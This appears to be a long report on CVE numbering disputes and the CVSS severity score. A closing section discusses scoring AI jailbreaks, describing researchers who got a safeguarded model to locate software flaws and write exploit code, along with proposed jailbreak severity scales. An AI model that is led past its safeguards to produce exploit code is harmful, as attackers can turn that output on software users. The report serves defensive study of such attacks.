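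MITRE tried to limit the conflict of interest by requiring vendors to follow CVE's rules even where their own criteria differed. It also expected them to assign CVE numbers to flaws they considered too minor for a public warning. The disputes over curl and Linux show how much discretion vendors still have.

In July 2019 a researcher reported that telling curl to wait an extremely long time before retrying a transfer could overflow the number and make curl retry much sooner. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, fixed this as an ordinary bug. Four years later an anonymous person obtained a CVE number for it, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. Other websites copied the rating, as Stenberg (2023) complained in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*.

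Stenberg asked MITRE to withdraw the entry. MITRE refused, citing "multiple perspectives" on whether the information was helpful, in a reply reproduced in curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023). It had used much the same phrase to justify the broad definition in 1999. MITRE kept the entry but marked it as disputed, and the NVD cut the entry's rating to 3.3. In *Bogus CVE follow-ups*, Stenberg (2023) announced that curl would try to become a CNA, since this seemed to be the only way to prevent such entries.

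In February 2026 a researcher asked MITRE to overrule the curl project, which had refused to assign a CVE number to a bug in how curl checked a website's certificate. An attacker could exploit the bug only if a user connected to an address that started with a stray dot, which the internet's normal naming system does not allow. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times in about four months and then agreed with its decision, as Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute*.

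Stenberg's curl team does not assign CVE numbers to problems it privately calls "lower than LOW". He argues that each numbered flaw it announces creates work for security teams around the world, because curl's code runs in roughly 30 billion installations. The concern is reasonable, but the policy would have been hard to reconcile with the 2002 rule that vendors should number even minor flaws.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, made the opposite choice when they became a CNA in February 2024. Kroah-Hartman set out their policy in *Documentation*, warning that "almost any bug might be exploitable" at that level of a system. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) explains that the team cannot rule out a danger just because it looks minor, since it cannot know how people will use the kernel. For example, a flaw that nobody can reach on one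 device may be easy to exploit on another.

Three developers reviewed all 16,514 changes across two series of kernel releases and gave CVE numbers to 863 of them, or about 5 per cent. They also withdrew 65 numbers after others objected. Companies that distribute Linux worried that their security teams could not keep up. The security blogger Jericho (2024), in *The Linux CNA*, agreed with several well-known researchers who had criticised the arrangement. Jones replied that the old method was worse because it had missed hundreds of security fixes, so people who installed only the fixes with CVE numbers had a false sense of safety.

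Suppose each team finds a bug that could crash its program, but only in an extremely rare configuration. The kernel developers would probably give it a CVE number, but Stenberg's team might well decide not to. Linux would then appear to have more vulnerabilities even if the two programs were equally safe. The risk tiers that signatories of the EU Code set for themselves are hard to compare for the same reason.

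### One funder and a possible rival

CVE is free to use, and by 2025 its funding depended on a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 15 April MITRE warned that the funding would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* reported that the extension was for 11 months, under a contract worth $57.8 million.

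The scare led to a non-profit CVE Foundation, meant to give the program more stable funding and a more international structure. Kent Landfield, a foundation officer who had joined the Editorial Board in 1999, argued that CVE was "too important to be vulnerable itself" (Security Boulevard, *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, 2025).

Others began to assign their own identifiers. A European scheme called Global CVE, or GCVE, has separate numbering authorities. One member of the CVE Board, the successor to the Editorial Board, feared that some flaws would appear only under GCVE, and organisations would have to follow two lists that might conflict. The member thought this would bring back the confusion that existed before 1999. The fear is plausible, but a second list also offers some protection if the American government stops paying for the first.

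CISA and MITRE later renegotiated the contract. The Board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said CVE had become a protected item in CISA's budget. This makes another sudden lapse less likely, though the money still comes from one agency.

Work that depends on the list, such as severity scoring, has been less stable. By December 2024, CISA had taken over some of this scoring from the NVD. That month, websites reported a "critical" flaw in curl that its developers had rated low. Stenberg (2024), in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*, traced the difference to CISA's score. Although developers can now decide whether a flaw gets a number, another organisation's score may still determine how serious it appears.

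### Flaws in AI models

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software vulnerabilities. If a bug in a chatbot's server lets one customer read another's conversations, it meets the 1999 definition because it gives an attacker access to restricted data.

The way developers supply their models could still have kept such a flaw off the list. The rules of the CVE Program (2014) excluded flaws that existed only in an online service under the vendor's full control. A flaw in an AI program that companies install on their own computers could therefore have received a number, but the same flaw in a chatbot available only through its developer's website could not. The rule made some sense, because customers of an online service usually have nothing to install when the vendor fixes a flaw, but it would have excluded flaws in many of the most widely used AI products. The program has since revised its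 rules several times, and version 4.1.0 of the *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (CVE Program, 2025) took effect in May 2025.

Jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, are harder to fit into the 1999 definitions. A user who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has not necessarily broken into an account, read private data or stopped a service. The model has produced text that its developer tried to prevent. This could count as an exposure because it breaks a reasonable policy, but one developer may forbid an answer that another allows, just as one organisation banned the finger service and another relied on it.

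It is also unclear what should count as one jailbreak. The same trick may work in thousands of wordings and on models from several companies, and a developer may block some of the wordings but not others. Giving each prompt a number would make the list unmanageable, while a single number for "role-play attacks" would be as vague as "buffer overflow". Existing scanners used similar enough levels of detail for Mann and Christey to borrow theirs, but someone would first have to choose a level for jailbreaks.

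## How did one severity score come to set patching priorities?

A CVE number identifies a software flaw but does not show how serious it is. To rate severity, most organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Its designers wanted security staff in different organisations to mean the same thing by "severe". Payment-card companies and the US government later wrote the score into their rules on which flaws organisations had to fix and how quickly.

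### From private scales to a public one

In July 2003 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the American president, commissioned a common score for vulnerabilities. John Chambers of Cisco and John Thompson of Symantec chaired the working group. The people who did the technical work came from Cisco, Symantec, Microsoft, eBay, Qualys, Internet Security Systems, MITRE and CERT/CC, the response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Three of them were still arguing about the score many years later, Art Manion of CERT/CC as a critic, and Sasha Romanosky and Peter Allor as defenders.

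Several of these organisations already had their own scales, such as CERT/CC's, which ran from 0 to 180. The council's report, *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004), also names the scales of Symantec, Internet Security Systems and Cisco. It objects that the scales measured different things, dealt mainly with computers on the internet and did not account for a customer's circumstances. A customer who bought products from two vendors could get two ratings for the same flaw, with no way to convert one into the other.

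The first formula multiplied 10 by three numbers for ease of access and by a weighted average of three kinds of loss. Confidentiality is lost when an attacker can read data, integrity when the attacker can change it, and availability when the system stops working. A flaw that a stranger could easily exploit over a network scored 10.0 if it caused a total loss of all three, but 3.3 if it caused a total loss of confidentiality alone. Analysts could raise that 3.3 to 5.0 by setting an "impact bias" for systems where secrecy mattered most.

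The council asked the government to help find an organization with technical expertise and a global outlook to manage the score permanently. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association of teams from governments, companies and universities, took over the score in 2005. According to Cisco's *FIRST Urges Wide-Scale Adoption of New Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (2005), FIRST considered itself uniquely qualified because its members already worked together across borders. Vendors kept a large role after the handover. FIRST's project manager for CVSS, Gavin Reid, worked for Cisco, and many of the early adopters sold security products.

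Reid, Mell and Scarfone (2007) acknowledged in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* that few outsiders had reviewed the first version. Organisations that scored the same flaws often disagreed. For instance, if a flaw in a website let an attacker target its visitors, some analysts scored the harm to the site and others the harm to the visitors. FIRST's working group settled many of these disagreements in version 2, which it released in June 2007. It also removed the impact bias from the main score, because analysts applied it inconsistently and the right bias depended on the customer. Customers could still adjust for their own priorities in an optional part of the score.

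### The formula and two worked cases

Versions 3.0 (2015) and 3.1 (2019) share one formula for the base score, the part meant to hold for every user at all times. An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and most of the answers have a fixed number. When the damage stays within the vulnerable component, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* page gives the calculation as follows:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
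- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw with no impact scores 0.

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet at will, without an account and without tricking anyone into clicking a link. The four answers have values of 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so exploitability is 3.887. A total loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability counts as 0.56. If the attacker gains complete control, all three losses are total, and impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873. Adding exploitability gives 9.760, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. If the attacker can read everything but change nothing, impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, the sum is 7.482 and the score is 7.5.

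| What the attacker causes | Impact | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of all three | 5.873 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Total loss of confidentiality and integrity | 5.177 | 9.1 | Critical |
| Total loss of confidentiality alone | 3.595 | 7.5 | High |
| Total loss of availability alone | 3.595 | 7.5 | High |
| Some loss of all three | 3.373 | 7.3 | High |

The first total loss adds about 3.6 points, the second 1.6 and the third only 0.7. The three kinds of loss also have equal weight, so a bug that lets strangers crash a server scores the same as one that lets them read everything on it.

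These weights come from expert judgment, not from records of damage. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains that FIRST's experts described a set of real flaws and labelled each one's severity by hand. FIRST then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the labels. They could not match every label, and the worst miss was half a point outside the intended range. For flaws whose damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, the equation includes a term raised to the 15th power, which the official specification does not explain.

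### Why Heartbleed scored 5.0

In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of the world's web servers. Anyone on the internet could use the flaw to read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the private keys that protected the site's traffic. Heartbleed did not directly let an attacker change data or stop the server.

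Heartbleed's base score in CVSS version 2 was 5.0, in the middle of the scale. *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) records that it was 7.5 in version 3. Most of the increase came from the rating for loss of confidentiality, which was "partial" in version 2 and "high" in version 3. If an analyst had chosen "low" in version 3, Heartbleed would have scored only 5.3.

Even with the highest confidentiality rating, Heartbleed scores 2.3 points below a full takeover. This order makes sense for a single server, because an attacker with complete control can read the data and do much more. But Heartbleed was so serious because of how many servers had the flaw and what an attacker could open with the stolen keys, and the base score counts neither. The first version of CVSS had an option to give confidentiality extra weight, and listed encryption software as a good candidate for it. FIRST removed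 that option from the base score seven years before Heartbleed.

CERT/CC also filled in the optional parts of version 2, which raised the score to 6.4. That was still only "medium".

### How the score gained legal and commercial force

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) made the base score easy to use by publishing free scores for the flaws on the CVE list. Its analysts scored more than 50,000 flaws under version 2 alone. FIRST expected each customer to adjust these scores, because a flaw matters less if a patch exists, nobody is attacking it, or the affected system is behind a firewall.

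Manion complained in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* that most customers skipped this step. In CERT/CC's CVSS version 2 records, 47 per cent of flaws had a high base score, but only 8 per cent still scored high once its staff had completed the other parts.

| Who uses the score | Cut-off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | 4.0, 7.0 and 9.0 in version 3 | A label of medium, high or critical, with no duty to act |
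| Payment-card industry | 4.0 | The merchant must resolve the flaw |
| US federal agencies, from 2019 | High and critical | 30 days to fix a high flaw, 15 days for a critical one |

The payment-card industry adopted CVSS version 2 in September 2007, within months of its release. According to FIRST's version 3.1 *User Guide*, merchants that process cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Version 4.0 of the card industry's rules uses the same cut-off and requires merchants to resolve such flaws when an external scan finds them. Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* puts more than 96 per cent of flaws at or above 4.0, while attackers exploit only about 5 per cent. Merchants must therefore fix almost every flaw, and the rule gives them little help in deciding which to fix first. Heartbleed's disputed score made no difference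 here, because even 5.0 was enough to fail a merchant.

For federal agencies, the exact rating matters more. In April 2019 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian agencies to fix flaws rated critical in internet-facing systems within 15 days and those rated high within 30. On the version 3 scale, an agency would have 15 days to fix the 9.8 flaw described above but 30 days to fix a leak like Heartbleed. If the takeover worked only after a user clicked a link, the flaw would score 8.8 and the agency would have 30 days to fix it.

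Private contracts can have the same effect. In *CVSS is dead to us*, the curl project announced that it had given up on CVSS and would judge severity from its own knowledge of the code. But some of curl's users have contracts that require them to deal with a scanner's alerts within a set number of business days, whatever the curl developers think of the flaw.

### The case against the score

In 2018 Jonathan Spring, Manion and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon published *Towards Improving CVSS*, the best-known critique. They argued that organisations were using the base score to measure risk, which it was never meant to do. Risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack and how much the victim would lose.

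They also found no justification for the formula. An analyst's answers rank flaws, so "high" is worse than "low", but they don't measure how much worse. Multiplying and adding such answers as though they were lengths may give a meaningless result. Manion compared this to adding "fastest" to "fastest". He also objected to the fixed weights. The operator of a safety-critical machine may care far more about keeping it running than about a data leak, yet the base score counts both losses equally.

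*Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) added that the score ignored consequences for human life. A flaw that stopped a medical device could get the same base score as one that stopped an office printer.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) tested whether people apply the score consistently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, they asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. One flaw let an attacker take over a computer when its owner opened a malicious PDF. About 60 per cent classed the attack as local, which matches FIRST's guidance because the fault is in a program on the computer. The rest classed it as a network attack, and many such files do arrive by email. Choosing network instead of local raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8.

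Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them changed their severity ratings. The share of individual ratings that changed may have been smaller. The researchers had also deliberately chosen questions that experienced users found difficult. But an earlier survey they cite, which used mostly random flaws and version 2, found that 38 per cent of ratings differed in severity from the NVD's.

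Better training might help a little, since 30 per cent of participants had never read the official documents, but Wunder and colleagues found that unclear questions explained the errors better than lack of experience. Although 85 per cent of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80 per cent found it useful.

In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether high severity scores predict attacks. They borrowed the method doctors had used to link smoking to lung cancer, matching exploited flaws with similar flaws that had no recorded attacks and checking whether high scores were more common in the exploited group. Fixing a flaw because of its high score was about as effective as choosing flaws at random. Published exploit code was a much better predictor of attacks, and an exploit for sale on the black market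 was better still.

Their evidence came from attacks that a security company had detected, so it would have missed those hardest to detect, and it concerned version 2 of the score. Still, the finding is a serious problem for any rule that sets deadlines by base score alone, because the main reason to patch quickly is that someone may attack.

### The defence, and a test of the formula

Defenders of CVSS mostly blame its users. In a mailing-list reply titled *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Bruce (2019), a member of Intel's product security team, called relying on the score alone a basic failure of vulnerability management. In the same discussion, Konrads Smelkovs (2019) pointed out that CVSS had helped companies decide which flaws needed an emergency fix and which could wait for the next routine update.

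In CyberScoop's *Infosec pros*, Allor blames the scorers and auditors. He said the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had only 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 flaws a year, so they lacked detailed knowledge of the flaws and assumed the worst. He said regulators and auditors then treated the analysts' scores as final. Romanosky conceded that the score was imperfect but had not seen anyone produce a better one.

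These replies answer the charge of misuse better than the objection to the formula. Mell and colleagues tested the formula in a paper whose second author, Spring, is a leading critic. They took the 66 most common combinations of answers, which cover 90 per cent of the flaws in the NVD. Twelve members of FIRST's CVSS group compared the combinations two at a time and chose the more severe one or called them equal. The researchers used a voting procedure to merge these choices into a single ranking, then found the set of scores closest to CVSS that fitted the ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

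Mell and colleagues conclude that people can safely use the formula without understanding how it works. It closely reproduces the opinions of the experts who maintain it, which weakens the claim that the arithmetic is arbitrary. But those opinions could be wrong about real damage. The experts may also have absorbed the existing ranking over years of use, even though the researchers told them to ignore it. They disagreed with one another on about 22 per cent of comparisons, and when one expert repeated the exercise, 28 per cent of the answers contradicted the earlier ones.

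The test did not measure the problem Wunder described, because the 12 experts started from completed answers. Two analysts who describe the same flaw differently will get different scores even if the formula is perfect.

### Why three rivals joined CVSS without replacing it

FIRST itself runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Romanosky, who helped develop it, explained that attackers did not always use the flaws with the highest CVSS scores. Allor considers EPSS very good on Microsoft and Adobe products but weak on routers and open-source software, where it has less data.

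Carnegie Mellon's alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the number with a decision tree. An organisation answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are using the flaw, whether the affected system is open to the internet and how badly an attack would hurt its work. The answers lead to one of four actions, from deferring the fix to making it immediately. CERT/CC's *Representing Information* lists the design goals, including transparent reasons and no unjustified conversion of words into numbers. SSVC meets most of the 2018 objections, but each organisation has to know its own systems well enough to answer the questions.

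The third alternative to the severity score is a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA began publishing it in November 2021 and told federal civilian agencies to fix new entries within about two weeks. A flaw with a score of 6 can therefore be more urgent than one with a score of 9.8. CISA kept its 2019 deadlines for high and critical flaws in force, so agencies had to meet both sets of deadlines.

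Suppose a vendor has just announced a flaw in the software that controls a water utility's pumps. Nobody has attacked it yet, so it is not on CISA's list. EPSS may have little data on such a specialised product. SSVC could work well, but only after the utility's staff have worked out where they use the software and what would happen if the pumps stopped. But the vendor can publish a CVSS score with the announcement, since an assessment takes about five minutes on average, according to participants in Wunder's study.

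CVSS also benefits from already being in the rules. To replace it, the card industry would have to find an equivalent of 4.0 on another scale, and every scanner and contract that uses the old number would have to change. Lock-in seems to be only part of the reason CVSS persists. SSVC is a workable alternative for a well-staffed organisation deciding what to patch, but none of the three alternatives provides what CVSS does, a quick severity rating for a new flaw that everyone can share.

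### What changed in version 4.0

More than half of the 25,000-plus flaws disclosed in 2022 had a high or critical base score, according to Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. An organisation that fixed only those would still have had to deal with more than 34 a day. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, released on 1 November 2023, is meant to get users to look beyond the base score. A score based only on the flaw's general features is now labelled "CVSS-B", and further letters show when information about threats or the local environment has been added, so readers can see when a score is incomplete.

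FIRST also dropped "scope", a question about whether damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Many of Wunder's experts had found it hard to answer. Analysts now rate the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. To replace the old equation, FIRST had experts rank groups of similar flaws by severity, then built a table of scores from the ranking, with small adjustments within each group. The table is easier to defend against the 2018 critique because it is based on the order of severity and involves less arithmetic on the answers.

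The new version scores leaks higher. Heartbleed's base score rises to 8.7, while a full takeover confined to one system scores 9.3. The gap between them has shrunk from 2.3 points to 0.6, although the leak is still rated "high" and the takeover "critical".

Version 4.0 also has six supplemental metrics, including one for physical safety, according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). A vendor can use the safety metric to warn that an attack might injure people, but this does not change the score. A customer can raise the score by recording a danger to people in the environmental part, which most organisations have tended to leave blank.

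The 2004 version already let customers account for casualties under "collateral damage", and version 2 mentioned loss of life. FIRST removed the collateral damage metric in version 3, so for eight years the most widely used severity score had no place to record that a flaw could kill someone. A way to record safety effects returned only after software had spread further into cars, medical devices and factories.

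Adoption of version 4.0 has been gradual. The NVD began to display its scores in 2024, mostly ones supplied by vendors, while the NVD's own analysts kept using version 3.1. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* says its advice also works for versions 3.0 and 3.1. During the changeover, the same flaw can have two official base scores. A leak like Heartbleed gets 7.5 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0. The payment-card rule refers to "the CVSS" without a version number, but both scores exceed the rule's threshold of 4.0, so the merchant has to fix the flaw either way.

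## Can a severity score for software flaws be adapted to AI jailbreaks?

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak kept Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. The US government treated the jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards, as a national security threat, but Anthropic considered it minor. The two sides had no common scale for severity, so Anthropic began drafting one modeled on CVSS.

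### A recall over one report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed letter" sent only to Anthropic, and the government had never before applied export controls to AI models or access to them. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).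 Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The export order was mandatory, although President Trump's executive order on frontier models, signed ten days earlier, had made government testing voluntary.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

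The government's reasoning is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, officials worried that attackers could use the same method to get offensive hacking help from a very capable model.

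Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It warned that if such a narrow finding justified a recall, frontier developers could release almost nothing. In this first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of flaws. By the end of the month, it had also tested the exploit code and found that at least eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

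Anthropic ran these comparisons on its own product, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. That judgement covered the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show that officials came to agree with Anthropic about the Amazon report.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department after weeks of negotiation. Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method, which Anthropic regarded as routine defensive work, more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

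### When a jailbreak releases nothing dangerous

Fable's filters are classifiers, like Meta's Llama Guard. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The first is prohibited uses, such as making ransomware. Anthropic also aims to block the second, "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which both criminals and professional testers do. It is less worried about the third, "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The fourth is benign work, such as installing patches.

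The filters block many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin, so a jailbreak can succeed without releasing anything dangerous. Someone who tricks Fable into finding a flaw that an ordinary scanner would detect has beaten the filter but gained very little. A more serious jailbreak might unlock one harmful behaviour, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a class of them. Anthropic considered all the Fable jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor and knew of no universal one.

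Developers need to make these distinctions because they cannot prevent every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A policy of recalling any model with a jailbreak would therefore eventually apply to every model.

### Four axes and five levels

Once Fable was back, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

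| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who knows the technique needs little skill or effort to use it | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
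| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The assessor first scores capability gain by comparing what the jailbreak makes possible with what people can already do using resources such as scanners, public hacking tools and other widely available AI models. If this score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use, and the assessment ends. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level.

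The assessor may then raise the level but cannot lower it. For example, Anthropic says the assessor might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others that the developer hasn't fixed.

The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down a bad result. But the developer can still argue for low initial scores, especially on capability gain, where a zero alone determines the level.

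The June jailbreak would probably be CJS-0 under these rules, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report. The draft favours the company's side of the argument because it measures what an attacker gains rather than whether a safeguard failed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had also told developers to count only marginal risk, so this approach isn't just self-interest.

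Adding the scores is more questionable, since it is open to the objection critics raised against CVSS, that ranks shouldn't be added. Anthropic has a partial defence because its levels are roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. If a technique does ten times as much damage per attack and works on ten times as many targets, multiplying the two makes sense. But the defence requires a point on each axis to represent about the same multiple of danger, and Anthropic based the draft on its experience of preventing misuse, not on measurements of harm.

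Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three axes, and another scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both total 7 and get the same provisional level, although the first gives experts serious help and the second gives attackers only a little. The assessor could then raise the first jailbreak's level but not lower the second's.

Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how urgently to respond. For the most severe class, it has promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. This class might include a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple a power grid.

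### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In the example, someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find the flaw.

If this happens in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The attacker gains something new, so the assessor gives a positive score for capability gain and moves on to the other three axes. If it happens today, the attacker gains nothing, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing.

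A CVSS base score doesn't change in this way because it rates what an attacker could do with the flaw itself. An unpatched server is just as vulnerable after scanners can detect the flaw. The CJS level instead rates how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, and those tools keep improving.

A CJS level therefore needs a date. It also needs careful interpretation, because it can fall while overall danger rises. Suppose that in January only one company's model can find a certain kind of well-hidden flaw, and only after a jailbreak. By September, three competitors sell models that find such flaws for anyone who asks. The January jailbreak drops to CJS-0, although many more attackers can now find these flaws.

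The lower level is useful to the first company, since blocking its own model would no longer achieve much, but it could badly mislead a government worried about attacks on hospitals. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its baseline excludes other foundation models.

### From Anthropic's draft to an industry proposal

Anthropic began work on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. By November the Frontier Model Forum had made its own proposal. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes: capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization.

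The proposal has a wider group of companies behind it. In June the Frontier Model Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI were not among the partners Anthropic had named. The Forum also runs a system for developers to share information about threats, where a common score could be useful. For instance, if OpenAI warned the others about a jailbreak, they could see at once how urgent OpenAI considered it.

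The Forum has no government members, but officials have had some influence on the work. Anthropic used government feedback in its draft. It has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and it has offered them earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security. These measures would help officials check a company's score, but they don't commit the government to accepting it.

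Four days before the export controls ended, the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. CAISI and the National Security Agency would also meet model developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The proposal would address the June dispute more directly than an industry score, because the government would need to assess a jailbreak before deciding whether to restrict a model.

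### Rival scores and their users

0DIN adapted CVSS to AI before Anthropic did. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* presents the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), a numeric score for comparing jailbreaks across models, topics and scenarios. 0DIN runs a bug bounty, which pays researchers for finding flaws, and uses JEF to sort the hundreds of submissions it receives each month. It has also connected JEF to garak and PyRIT, testing tools from NVIDIA and Microsoft, so other testers can easily adopt the score.

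JEF and the CJS scale could rank the same jailbreaks differently. One of JEF's main dimensions is how many models a jailbreak affects, whereas the breadth axis in Anthropic's CJS scale counts the tasks and targets the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that gets mildly forbidden answers from ten companies' chatbots might score high on 0DIN's JEF and still be rated CJS-0.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). According to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. It is still a draft, but it has an online calculator. AIVSS covers flaws in AI systems generally, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents, but focuses first on risks from agents. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,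 NIST, the National Security Agency and MITRE. Some of the organisations behind the competing scales therefore already work together, which could make a merger easier.

Other scores rate how well a whole model resists attack. The consortium MLCommons has a trial benchmark that compares a system's safety in normal use with its safety under jailbreak attempts, and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap" (MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*). The non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models and ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its tests cover chemical and biological attacks as well as hacking. These results can help a customer choose between models, but a developer that has just received a report of a new jailbreak needs a score for that jailbreak.

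### Who assigns the score, and for which harms

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by AI companies will have the same credibility problem as one that software vendors use to rate flaws in their own products. A developer has a reason to prefer a low severity rating, particularly now that the government has shown that a jailbreak can get a product pulled from the market. The newsletter would prefer that OWASP or another body with a broader membership take over the work.

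The history of CVSS gives this proposal some support. Vendors helped create that score too, but FIRST soon took it over. AI companies still have to be involved in scoring jailbreaks, because they know their safeguards best and can see how people use their models. They could supply the evidence and let someone else assign the severity level.

Even a neutral assessor would face difficult choices, because the draft rates a "technique" and people may disagree about where one technique ends and another begins. If five similar prompts each reveal a different kind of software flaw, one assessor might treat them as a single jailbreak and give it a high score for breadth, while another might count five narrow jailbreaks and give each a low score.

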